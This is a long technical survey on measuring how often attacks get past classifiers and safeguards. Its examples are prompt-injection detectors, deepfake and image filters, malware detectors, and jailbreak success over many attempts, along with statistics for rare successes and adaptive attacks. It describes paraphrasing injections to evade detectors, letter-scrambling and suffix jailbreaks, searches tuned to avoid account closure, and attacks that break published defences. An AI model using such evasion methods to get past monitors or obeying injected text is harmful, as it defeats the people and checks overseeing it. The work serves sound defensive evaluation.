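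The smaller version's high miss rate partly reflects its lower false alarm rate. The author also reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of harmless documents. For instructions that change the model's task, this raised the three detectors' miss rates from 69%, 69% and 97% to 99%, 96% and 100%. Their modest success at the original thresholds came mostly from flagging a lot of documents.

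Testing whether attacks work can reverse a ranking based on miss rate alone. *Confidently Wrong* used a language model to paraphrase 91 of the hidden instructions to read like ordinary prose, and kept whichever version the detector scored lowest. This raised the miss rate of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 from 59% to 99%, but the share of instructions that worked on the smaller Qwen model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. After paraphrasing, 15.4% of the attacks both went undetected and worked. The paper does not give the corresponding figure for the original versions, but it was probably about 23% (59% of 38.5%), since missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones. An attacker would therefore probably have succeeded more often with the original text.

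The paraphrasing did not select for instructions that still worked, so a better attacker could keep more of them effective. The author therefore treats 15% as a lower bound on what paraphrasing can achieve.

### Media classifiers without a second check

Budhkar and colleagues trained classifiers to separate photographs from images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their attack changes only a horizontal band at the top or bottom of the image, where people often put captions. The band covers 22% of the image's height, and no pixel value in it changes by more than 16/255. They optimised the changes to survive simulated resizing, compression and screenshots.

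On one slice of the test data, the attack raised the share of synthetic images that the classifier labelled as real from 1.0% to 35.6%. In another evaluation, the share rose from 5.5% to 34.5% with a single pattern for all images, and to 78% with a separate pattern for each image. The paper doesn't state which kind of attack produced the 35.6%, but the number is close to the single-pattern result.

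The 78% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Budhkar and colleagues describe a dataset that is half synthetic and report an accuracy of 88.5% under this attack. If the classifier got 78% of the synthetic half wrong, its accuracy could be at most 61%. Perhaps the slower attack was run on only a small part of the synthetic images, in which case the 78% is based on few examples. The 35.6% fits the reported accuracy and is safer to use.

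Nobody tested whether people notice the altered bands, so 35.6% is an upper limit on this attack's undetected success rate. In one of the perception experiments described earlier, participants flagged 42% of images with changes of up to 16/255. If reviewers caught the same share of the images that fooled this classifier, the rate would be about 21%. But a change confined to a band may be easier or harder to see than one spread over the whole picture.

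An attacker without access to the classifier has to rely on transfer, where inputs altered to fool one classifier also fool another. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake classifiers from six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They altered 2,000 deepfakes to fool each classifier, using two attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested the altered deepfakes on the other 59, for a total of 3,540 ordered source-target pairs per attack. Both attacks fooled the source classifier more than 99% of the time. On the other classifiers, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and 19.5% for an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Attacks transferred more often between classifiers with the same architecture, pretraining or training data.

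These averages describe an attacker who picks one substitute at random. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many deepfakes had at least one altered version that fooled the target. They found that 64.5% did, even when they excluded substitutes that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all the manipulated images in the target's training data.

Under those restrictions, each deepfake had 60 to 80 altered versions, made by running two attacks on each of 30 to 40 substitutes. An attacker with no feedback from the platform doesn't know which version will work. Uploading them all would reach the 64.5%, but it would also give the platform 60 or more chances to notice nearly identical files. A second check could therefore matter much more for this attacker than for one who submits a single version, and the experiment can't measure that difference. As the authors argue, a low transfer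 rate from one substitute is poor evidence of security, but the 64.5% is not the success rate of an ordinary upload.

### How far the tests are from live systems

The tests of Jev and the prompt-injection detectors come closest to deployment because they use released products. In the other studies, researchers trained the classifiers themselves, and some of those classifiers would make poor products. On average, the 60 deepfake classifiers rated a random deepfake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine image 75% of the time when the test mixed several kinds of manipulation, and 63% of the time on a second dataset. Attacks may transfer differently between better classifiers.

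Deployed classifiers also rarely receive the original file. Budhkar and colleagues simulate the processing that images go through first, but their results don't show how much it matters. They compare unattacked images with images attacked through the simulated processing, and the increase in errors comes from the attack. To measure the effect of the processing, they would have to run an ordinary attack with and without it. Real platforms may also process images in ways the simulation leaves out.

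An evasion attack on a malware detector has to produce a working program. Yang and colleagues alter feature values, which is easier than editing the files, under rules meant to keep the program intact. They report results for malware from the same period as the classifier's training data, but found similar results with files from two months later.

A longer delay could matter more. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests Android malware classifiers at increasing intervals after training. As the interval grew, accuracy fell on both ordinary and attacked files, and in some configurations attacks became more successful. Retraining on newer data reduced the loss of robustness but did not remove it, so a success rate measured at launch will probably go out of date. Some drift checks look at whole batches of files. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*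 (2026) scores altered malware with statistics that compare distributions. Such a check might detect a thousand altered files but miss a single one.

The tests of prompt injection used mild attacks on undefended models. The hidden instructions made the models answer in another language or repeat a scam, for example, while a deployed assistant may be able to send emails or open files. The two Qwen models were small, and their instructions contained no warning about injected text. The choice of samples also made a large difference to the results. In an earlier version of its test, *Confidently Wrong* counted harmless requests, such as one for a book recommendation, as attacks. The detectors correctly ignored these requests, so the results understated how well they worked.

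Harmless samples can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, so Jev would probably flag far fewer than 27% of ordinary messages. But harmful messages are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test. If 1 message in 1,000 were harmful and Jev flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, then out of 100,000 messages it would flag 79 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, and reviewers would see about 13 false alarms for every real case. The test's result of zero undetected successes depends on reviewers still recognising the real cases among those false alarms.

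## Sampling error, rare successes and repeated attempts

Li and colleagues found no undetected successes among 79 harmful requests, but the true rate could still be 3% or 4%. Every simulated rate has some error of this kind, because the operator tests only a sample of what an adversary might submit. If the true rate is *p* and the operator draws *n* inputs independently, the estimate has a standard error of

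√(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 1,000 copyrighted images, 135 got past both the filter and the reviewer, so the estimated success rate is 13.5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 11.4% to 15.6%. Halving its width takes four times as many images.

### Small samples and zero counts

This formula works badly when there are few inputs or few successes. For the example with three successes in five images, it gives an interval from 17% to 103%. An exact interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes in five would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These limits are about 15% and 95%, so the operator can learn very little from five images.

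If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the standard error formula gives zero, which is plainly wrong. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of *n* failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no attack succeeds in 79 trials, the upper limit on the success rate is 3.7%. With no success in 1,000 trials, it is 0.3%. Bootstrapping, which redraws at random from the observed results, gives an uninformative interval of 0% to 0% in these cases, because every redraw from a set of failures contains only failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which tests repeated attacks on chatbots, points this out and gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead. That is the limit for 100 trials with a two-sided interval, which is a little wider than a one-sided interval.

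The 3/n upper limit assumes that trials are independent. If an operator makes 100 attempts on each of ten images and none succeeds, the limit is 0.3% if all 1,000 attempts are independent. But if each image either always or never gets through, the operator has effectively run only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. More generally, if each image gets *m* attempts and outcomes for the same image have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent attempts. With 20 attempts on each of 50 images and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts give an estimate about as precise as 95 independent attempts would.

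When an operator compares two classifiers on the same images, the result for each image matters as well as the totals, because the totals don't show how many images fooled only one classifier. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, changes of up to 8/255 fooled Engstrom-Robust on 48% of 200 images and Rice-Overfit on 42%, a difference of 12 images. If only 20 images fooled one classifier but not the other, the split was 16 to 4, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time if the classifiers were equally easy to fool. If there were 60 such images, the split was 36 to 24, and the probability rises to about 16%.

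With a miss probability function, the estimate is an average of probabilities, so its sampling error is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by √n. In the five-image example this error is 0.20, slightly less than the 0.22 from counting verdicts. With 1,000 images in the same proportions it falls to about 0.013, well below the error of 0.05 from fitting the curve to 30 answers.

### When successes are very rare

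Simple counting becomes impractical when the success rate, p, is very small. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the error should be judged relative to the rate, and that keeping this relative error constant takes a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/p. For a standard error of a tenth of the rate, the operator needs about 100/p samples, which is 10,000 for a rate of 1% and 100 million for a rate of one in a million. At the lower rate, a test with 1,000 samples would almost certainly find no successes.

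Adaptive multilevel splitting gets around this by breaking a rare event into a series of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use it to estimate how often random changes to an input make a neural network fail. They need a score that shows how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, this is the highest score it gives to any wrong class minus its score for the right one, so the classifier makes an error when the result reaches zero. The procedure is:

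1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations from the chosen distribution, for example uniformly from all those within the size limit.
2. Calculate the score for each and sort them.
3. Set a level that the top 10% reach. If this level would be above zero, set it to zero.
4. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of perturbations that reach the level.
5. Stop if the level is zero. Also stop, and report a probability of zero, if the running estimate has fallen below a chosen minimum.
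6. Discard the perturbations below the level, and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
7. Move each copy by many small random steps, such as 1,000, rejecting any step that takes it below the level or outside the size limit. Then go back to step 2.

The moves in step 7 spread the copies over the whole region above the level. If the distribution isn't uniform, the rule for accepting steps must also favour more probable perturbations. If each of the first six rounds keeps 10% of the perturbations, and 40% reach zero in the seventh, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

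Each round of moves takes 10 million runs of the network, so this example takes about 60 million. Plain sampling would need about 250 million for a standard error of 10%. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. If the probability were a million times smaller, splitting would need six more rounds, for a total of about 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need 250 trillion.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Researchers had already formally proved that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest even with 10 billion samples. By the 3/n rule, the probability of violating each of those eight was probably below 3 in 10 billion. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.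 Both methods correctly estimated a probability of zero for the 328 properties that the network could not violate.

On image classifiers, splitting saved less time. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, splitting took a few minutes and plain sampling about twenty. For a larger network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and plain sampling about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For rarer failures, repeated runs of splitting gave nearly the same answer, and the estimates stabilized as the number of moves increased. This supports the estimates but doesn't confirm them, because runs can also agree when they all miss the same small region.

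In importance sampling, the tester instead draws from another distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. If half of the draws fail and the failures have an average weight of 2 in a million, the estimated failure rate is 1 in a million. Bai and colleagues centre the new distribution on the most probable failing inputs, which they find by solving a series of optimisation problems. In one small test with a neural network, making failures rarer raised the relative error from 2.5 to 10 with their method and from 5 to 55 with uniform sampling.

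The new distribution has to cover every region where failures occur. If there are two such regions and the tester samples around only one, the estimate is too low unless a sample happens to land in the other. Such a rare hit gets an enormous weight and ruins the estimate. For a network with only ten inputs and two layers of 20 units, Bai and colleagues needed 217 centres. An image filter has thousands of inputs and a far larger network. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for such problems because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

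Both methods measure how often a network fails under a distribution the tester chose, not how often an adversary's search succeeds. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum probability in step 5 to e^−250, or about 10^−109. In the flat-boundary example from Sutton and colleagues, random perturbations twice as long as the adversary needed crossed the boundary with a probability below 10^−192. Because that probability is below the minimum, splitting would report zero for a classifier that an adversary could fool with half the permitted change. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are when the adversary is effective.

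The methods suit an adversary whose attempts are random, such as an uploader who applies random crops and colour filters without knowing why some get through. The tester would then sample from the uploader's distribution of alterations. But an uploader with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt may make 10,000 attempts.

### The same average, different risks

If every image has a 1% chance of getting through on each independent attempt, about 63% of images will get through within 100 attempts, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. If instead one image in 100 always gets through and the rest never do, only 1% will get through however many attempts the uploader makes. A test with one attempt per image gives a success rate of 1% on average in both cases.

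For a one-attempt rate of *p*, the success rate within *N* attempts lies between *p* and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, provided the attempts on each input are independent. Where it lies in that range depends on how much the chance of success varies between inputs. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections hijacked Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every input had the same chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

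The averages can still mislead if the adversary will accept any input. The success rate within N attempts describes an adversary who needs to get a particular image past the filter and keeps retrying it. If 1% of images always get through and the rest never do, an uploader who tries 100 different random images has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

An operator who has made 100 attempts on every input can directly estimate the success rate within any smaller number of attempts, but needs a model to extrapolate beyond 100. If five of the 100 attempts on an input succeeded, the probability that ten attempts chosen at random from them include at least one success is 41.6%. Averaging this probability over all inputs gives the estimated success rate within ten attempts.

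### Extrapolating to more attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose such a model for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They assume that request *i* has its own fixed chance θᵢ of yielding on each attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

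θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

The average chance is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises as the chance approaches zero, so many requests have very little chance of being answered.

The tester makes *n* attempts on each of *K* requests and counts the successes, kᵢ, for each. Under this model the counts follow a beta-binomial distribution, and the tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, by maximising

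Σ log B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − K log B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. It would be simpler to calculate kᵢ/n for each request and fit a curve to those shares, but this would treat a request that resisted all 100 attempts as if its chance were exactly zero. By the 3/n rule, its chance could be as high as 3%.

The success rate within N attempts is then

1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

For large N, the share of requests that have not yet yielded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The tester already knows this share after n attempts, so β drops out of the extrapolation:

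rate within N = 1 − (1 − rate within n) × (n/N)^α

One attack tested by Feng and colleagues scrambles the letters and capitals of a request at random. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α was 0.37, so after ten times as many attempts, the attack still fails on 10^(−0.37), or 43%, of the requests it had failed on before. If it succeeds on 75% of requests within 100 attempts, 25% remain. After 1,000 attempts, 43% of those would remain, or 10.7% of the total, so the predicted success rate is 89.3%. The paper's own prediction was 89.4%, and the measured rate was 92.6%.

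A larger α means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper says that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but the formula implies the opposite.) The results for GPT-4.1-mini, as one of the two judges scored them, show how much this matters:

| Attack | α | One attempt, from the fitted model | Predicted for 1,000 attempts | Measured for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, which adds a suffix written by a trained model | 0.16 | 27% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
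| Random scrambling of letters | 0.37 | 15% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, which rewrites the request | 0.99 | 20% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The attack that did best on a single attempt did worst within 1,000. Scrambling letters had already overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts.

The full test covered 159 requests and every combination of three attacks, two chatbots and two judges. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on every request to find the true rates. They then used their method to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts from a random 100 of these attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

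The baseline was weak because it takes kᵢ/n as each request's true chance of success. It predicts that a request that succeeded once in 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 1,000, and that one that never succeeded never will. Its prediction for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost equal to the share of requests that succeeded within the first 100. The method's average error of 1.66 percentage points is still impressive, but nine of its 12 predictions were too low and only two were too high, so an operator who relies on such forecasts would underestimate the danger more often than overestimate it. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

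The method needs few attempts. The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request instead of 100, and 1.3 points with 200. Spreading the attempts over more requests also helps. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

Inverting the formula also gives the number of attempts an adversary needs for a given success rate. In the letter-scrambling example, going from 75% to 95% would take about 7,700 attempts. With an α of 0.81, it would take about 730. Feng and colleagues checked three such forecasts for a target of 95%, using 200 attempts per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These tests were fairly easy because none required extrapolating beyond about two and a half times the original 200 attempts.

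### Inputs that never yield

A beta distribution gives every request some chance of succeeding, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. But a request may contain a word that the system always blocks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that gives a share of requests exactly zero chance, though they don't use it in their main test.

*Depth, Not Breadth* needed this extension because its attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and rarely or never for many others, and no single beta distribution could fit both groups. In Feng and colleagues' own data, the beta distribution also clearly failed a statistical test in two of the 12 combinations and was borderline in one other. They attribute this to an unusually large number of requests on which attacks succeeded almost always or almost never.

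The difference may grow with the number of attempts. In the letter-scrambling example, 25% of requests had not yielded after 100 attempts. If 10% of all requests can never yield, and α is still 0.37 for the others, the rate within 1,000 attempts is 83.6% instead of 89.3%. Within a million attempts, it is 89.5% instead of 99.2%. With 100 attempts per request, the operator can hardly distinguish these cases, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding per attempt looks like one that never yields. The published test extrapolates by a factor of ten, and it would be unwise to trust the formula much further without more data.

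### Are the attempts independent?

The extrapolation assumes that each request's chance of success stays the same and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Feng and colleagues generated all their attempts separately and measured the true rate from the same pool. Their test therefore checks whether the beta distribution fits when attempts are independent, but it can't show whether the assumptions hold for real attacks.

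An image filter normally gives the same result when the same file is submitted again, so 100 identical uploads count as one attempt. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged request may succeed on a later attempt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when a check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

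Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, 63% of the requests on which the attack never succeeds will have at least one recorded success within 100 attempts. The beta-binomial method would extrapolate these errors, since it treats the attacker, chatbot and judge as one process. An operator can reduce the problem by checking the first recorded success for each request by hand, and checking the next one if the first is false.

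Attempts are dependent if the adversary learns from refusals. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested frontier chatbots with fixed templates and with attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. The templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each chatbot. With the rewriting attacks, most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further attempts added little. Extrapolating from the first few rewrites as if they were independent draws could therefore give far too high a success rate for 1,000 rewrites.

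Early successes alone don't prove dependence, though, because even with independent attempts the easy requests tend to succeed first, which lowers the success rate among those that remain. A better check is to keep repeating every request after its first success and compare the success rate in the first 50 attempts with the rate in the last 50. If the attempts are independent, the two rates should differ only by chance. A clear difference means that the attack is learning or the system is changing, so the formula doesn't apply.

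### Published rates for many attempts

Some AI companies publish success rates for more than one attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results on a later Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
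| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Opus 5's and Fable 5's rates grow more slowly than they would with equal chances. Fable 5.1's don't, but it had only five successes in 7,124 runs, a one-attempt rate of 0.07% before rounding. The exact interval would extend from 0.02% to 0.16% even if all the runs were independent, which they probably were not, because the benchmark has only 37 scenarios.

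Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which Gray Swan's attack software made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the software on the same scenarios against earlier models. Without extra safeguards, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With probes that screen incoming text for hidden instructions, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios. The probes cut the success rate per attempt by 78%, but cut the number of scenarios with a successful attempt by only 42%. The per-attempt figure therefore greatly overstates how much the probes would hinder an adversary with 200 attempts.

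Although the test includes 8,000 attempts on each version, the share of scenarios with at least one success is estimated from only 40 scenarios. The exact confidence interval for 31 out of 40 runs from about 62% to 89%. A beta distribution that matches both this share and the 9.26% success rate per attempt has an α of about 0.36. Under that distribution, about 87% of scenarios would have at least one success within 1,000 attempts, assuming that every scenario can be attacked successfully.

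Results for one kind of task may not predict results for another. According to VentureBeat, the system card for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, reported a success rate of zero in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and 78.6% succeeded by the 200th without safeguards, or 57.1% with them. Many developers publish less than this. VentureBeat compared companies' safety documents in 2026 and found that Google gave no prompt injection score for its Gemini 3 models, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, which can't be compared fairly with a rate for many attempts.

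### Succeeding before getting caught

None of these rates accounts for the possibility that repeated attempts may expose the adversary. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt test deliberately permissive, partly because each additional attempt raises a real attacker's risk of detection.

The simplest model of this risk has three possible outcomes for each attempt. With probability *s*, it succeeds unnoticed. With probability *c*, the platform catches the adversary and closes the account. Otherwise nothing happens and the adversary tries again. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the adversary succeeds before getting caught is

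s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s/(s + c)

With *s* at 1% and *c* at 4%, this is 20%, however patient the adversary is. Without any risk of getting caught, the adversary would have a 63% chance within 100 attempts and would eventually succeed. If the adversary has time for only N attempts, the probability is

s/(s + c) × (1 − (1 − s − c)^N)

which is 8% for ten attempts.

This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An uploader might accept any image and try a new one each time, on a platform that closes the account when the reviewer notices an alteration but does nothing when the filter blocks an upload. In the first section's example, *s* and *c* are then 18% and 72% for heavy alterations, and 9% and 1% for light ones. Heavy alterations are twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but over repeated attempts they succeed before the account closes 20% of the time, compared with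 90% for light ones.

The platform could change this by also closing accounts when the filter blocks an upload. Every failed attempt would then end the campaign, and the success rates would go back to 18% and 9%. The cost is that every false alarm by the filter would close an innocent user's account. A platform might therefore allow several strikes. If it closes the account only the *r*th time it catches the uploader, the probability of at least one unnoticed success is

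1 − (c/(s + c))^r

At 20% per strike, three strikes raise the probability of success to 49%. The same formula applies to an uploader with *r* accounts, if the platform can't link them. Ten accounts would raise the probability to 89%, so the price of a new account may matter more than small improvements to the filter.

As with repeated attempts, the operator should calculate the probability for each input before averaging. If *s* and *c* are both 2% for half of the images, and *s* is zero and *c* is 6% for the other half, the averages are again 1% and 4%. The success rate is 25%, but calculating it from the averages gives 20%.

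The model also assumes that the adversary makes one attempt at a time and that the platform reacts before the next. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes makes all the attempts at once, so catching one doesn't stop the others. A two-day review queue has a similar effect, because an uploader can make hundreds of attempts in the meantime.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

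A platform can make repeated attempts riskier for attackers by keeping a record of them. A query-tracking detector stores a compact fingerprint of each recent upload, compares every new upload with the stored ones, and raises an alarm when an account has sent too many near-copies. A trial-and-error attack produces a long series of nearly identical images, even if each one looks harmless on its own. The deepfake attacker who uploads every altered version of one file would also produce such a series.

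A detector that looks for repeated near-copies can raise a false alarm when someone edits a holiday photo five times and uploads every version. If it compares uploads only within one account, an attacker can divide the search among many accounts. If it compares them across all accounts, thousands of people who share the same popular picture will look like one attacker. The operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on whole upload histories of ordinary users.

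A query-tracking detector's verdict depends on what the account uploaded before, so the simulation can no longer treat each image separately. The operator has to simulate whole campaigns, with the uploads in order and assigned to accounts, and count the campaigns that end in an unnoticed success. Each campaign is then one trial when calculating the confidence interval. If none of 50 campaigns of 5,000 uploads each succeeds, the upper limit on the campaign success rate is still about 6%, even though the simulation has processed 250,000 uploads.

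The cost of a campaign also depends on which queries count against the adversary. In the labels-only attack described earlier, the uploader looks for the point on the way to the copyrighted image where the filter starts to block. Dividing the path into 1,024 small steps gives at least three ways to find this point:

| Search | Average uploads | Average blocked uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the remaining distance each time | 10 | 5 |
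| Take large steps of 32 until blocked, then go back and take small ones | About 33 | About 2 |
| Take one small step at a time until blocked | About 512 | 1 |

An attack has to repeat this search along many different paths. If every upload counts equally, halving is the most efficient method. But if the platform closes an account after 50 blocked uploads and doesn't limit the others, halving can search only about ten paths, while small steps can search about 50, though they take some 25,000 uploads. A simulation that counts only the total number of queries would miss the small-step attack, because it would look far too inefficient.

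Small steps are much less attractive against a query-tracking detector because they produce hundreds of near-copies per path. If the detector raises an alarm after 100 near-copies, the uploader can't finish one average search with small steps. Large steps followed by small ones would get through about three paths, with only six blocked uploads. Halving would get through ten, with 50 blocked uploads, and would reach both limits at about the same time. The operator should run all three searches against the platform's actual rules and record blocked uploads and near-copies separately.

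## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

An uploader who knows that a platform counts near-copies will choose a search that produces few of them. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knew the defence it has to beat. When researchers re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, their success rate often rose from a few percent to nearly 100%.

### Detectors of altered images, 2017 to 2021

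In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors that other researchers had recently proposed. They simulated an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its design but not its parameters or exact training data, and one who knows everything. They defeated all ten detectors, even when the attacker didn't know the parameters.

One of the ten detectors was a classifier with an extra class for altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images and correctly labelled half of the rest, so about 0.75% succeeded undetected. The attacker with full access succeeded on every image. The attacker without access to the parameters practised on a similar classifier trained on different data and succeeded 98% of the time.

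Adaptive attacks can require larger changes to an image, which matters if a person also looks at the images. Carlini and Wagner measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Fooling an unprotected digit classifier took a change of 2.05 on average, and the detector that adds an extra class raised this only to 2.26 for an attacker with full access. Another detector, which checks whether an image resembles training images of the same class, raised it to 3.81. Carlini and Wagner thought that people would begin to notice changes of that size. A detector that fails on its own can therefore still help a human reviewer, so the operator has to simulate the detector and the reviewer together. But on small colour photographs, the same detector was useless even against an attacker unaware of it, because it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than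 the originals.

By 2020, most designers were running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. They got past all thirteen, though not always completely. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255:

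| Defence | Measure | Designers' result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with deliberately erratic gradients, plus robustness training | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Test of how noise changes the classifier's scores | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Classifier with a separate detector for each class | Accuracy under attack | 30% | 11% |
| Classifier built entirely from such detectors | Accuracy under attack | 55% | 37% |
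| Averaging over mixtures with other images | Accuracy under attack | About 57% | 43.9% |

The corrections range from 13 percentage points to all of the claimed protection, so readers can't apply a standard reduction to published figures.

The noise test shows how a reasonable adaptive evaluation can fail. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. Some attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back across. Others go so far past it that the classifier becomes abnormally confident. The detector catches both. Its designers had tried an attack that withstands noise, but the attack's images still gave abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for scores like those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. When they also accounted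 for the noise, it caught none, even though it mistakenly flags some unaltered images.

Some of the original evaluations contained warning signs. An attacker who knows the defence should do much better than one who doesn't, but the mixing defence's accuracy fell only from 63.4% against an unaware attacker to about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that this attack averaged the results of several failed attacks, when it should have averaged the gradients at each step.

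Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack's designers had run it on four of the thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded on two of them, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### Satisfying two conditions at once

To fool a classifier and escape a separate detector at once, attacks usually give each condition a score, add the scores, and search for the image with the lowest total. Suppose the classifier score is below zero when the image fools the classifier, and the detector score is below zero when the detector misses the image:

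| Image | Classifier score | Detector score | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | −2 | Caught |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Gets past both |

The search selects A, although only B succeeds, because it uses the permitted perturbation to fool the classifier more thoroughly than necessary. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste. Counting the detector score twice would fix this example, since the totals become −1 for A and −1.5 for B. But the attacker doesn't know the right weight in advance, and a weight that works at the start of a search may be wrong by the end.

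Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the problem by working at each step only on a condition that the image doesn't yet meet. One version of their attack also avoids steps that undo progress on the other condition. They tested it on four detectors that nobody had broken before. The attacker had to make the classifier output one particular wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error. The new results in this table are for the better version of the attack:

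| What the detector looks for | Earlier success rate | New rate, limit about 2.5/255 | New rate, limit 8/255 | New rate, limit 8/255, half of harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of weaknesses planted as bait | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Unusual activity inside the classifier | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
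| Unusual patterns in neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The false alarm rate is 5% in every column except the last. With the larger perturbation limit, the attack cut the classifiers' accuracy to 0%, and the detectors caught 0% of the attack images. Even an operator who flagged half of all harmless images would have stopped fewer than half of the attacks.

### Defences for language models

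*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported the same pattern for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its attacks broke twelve defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

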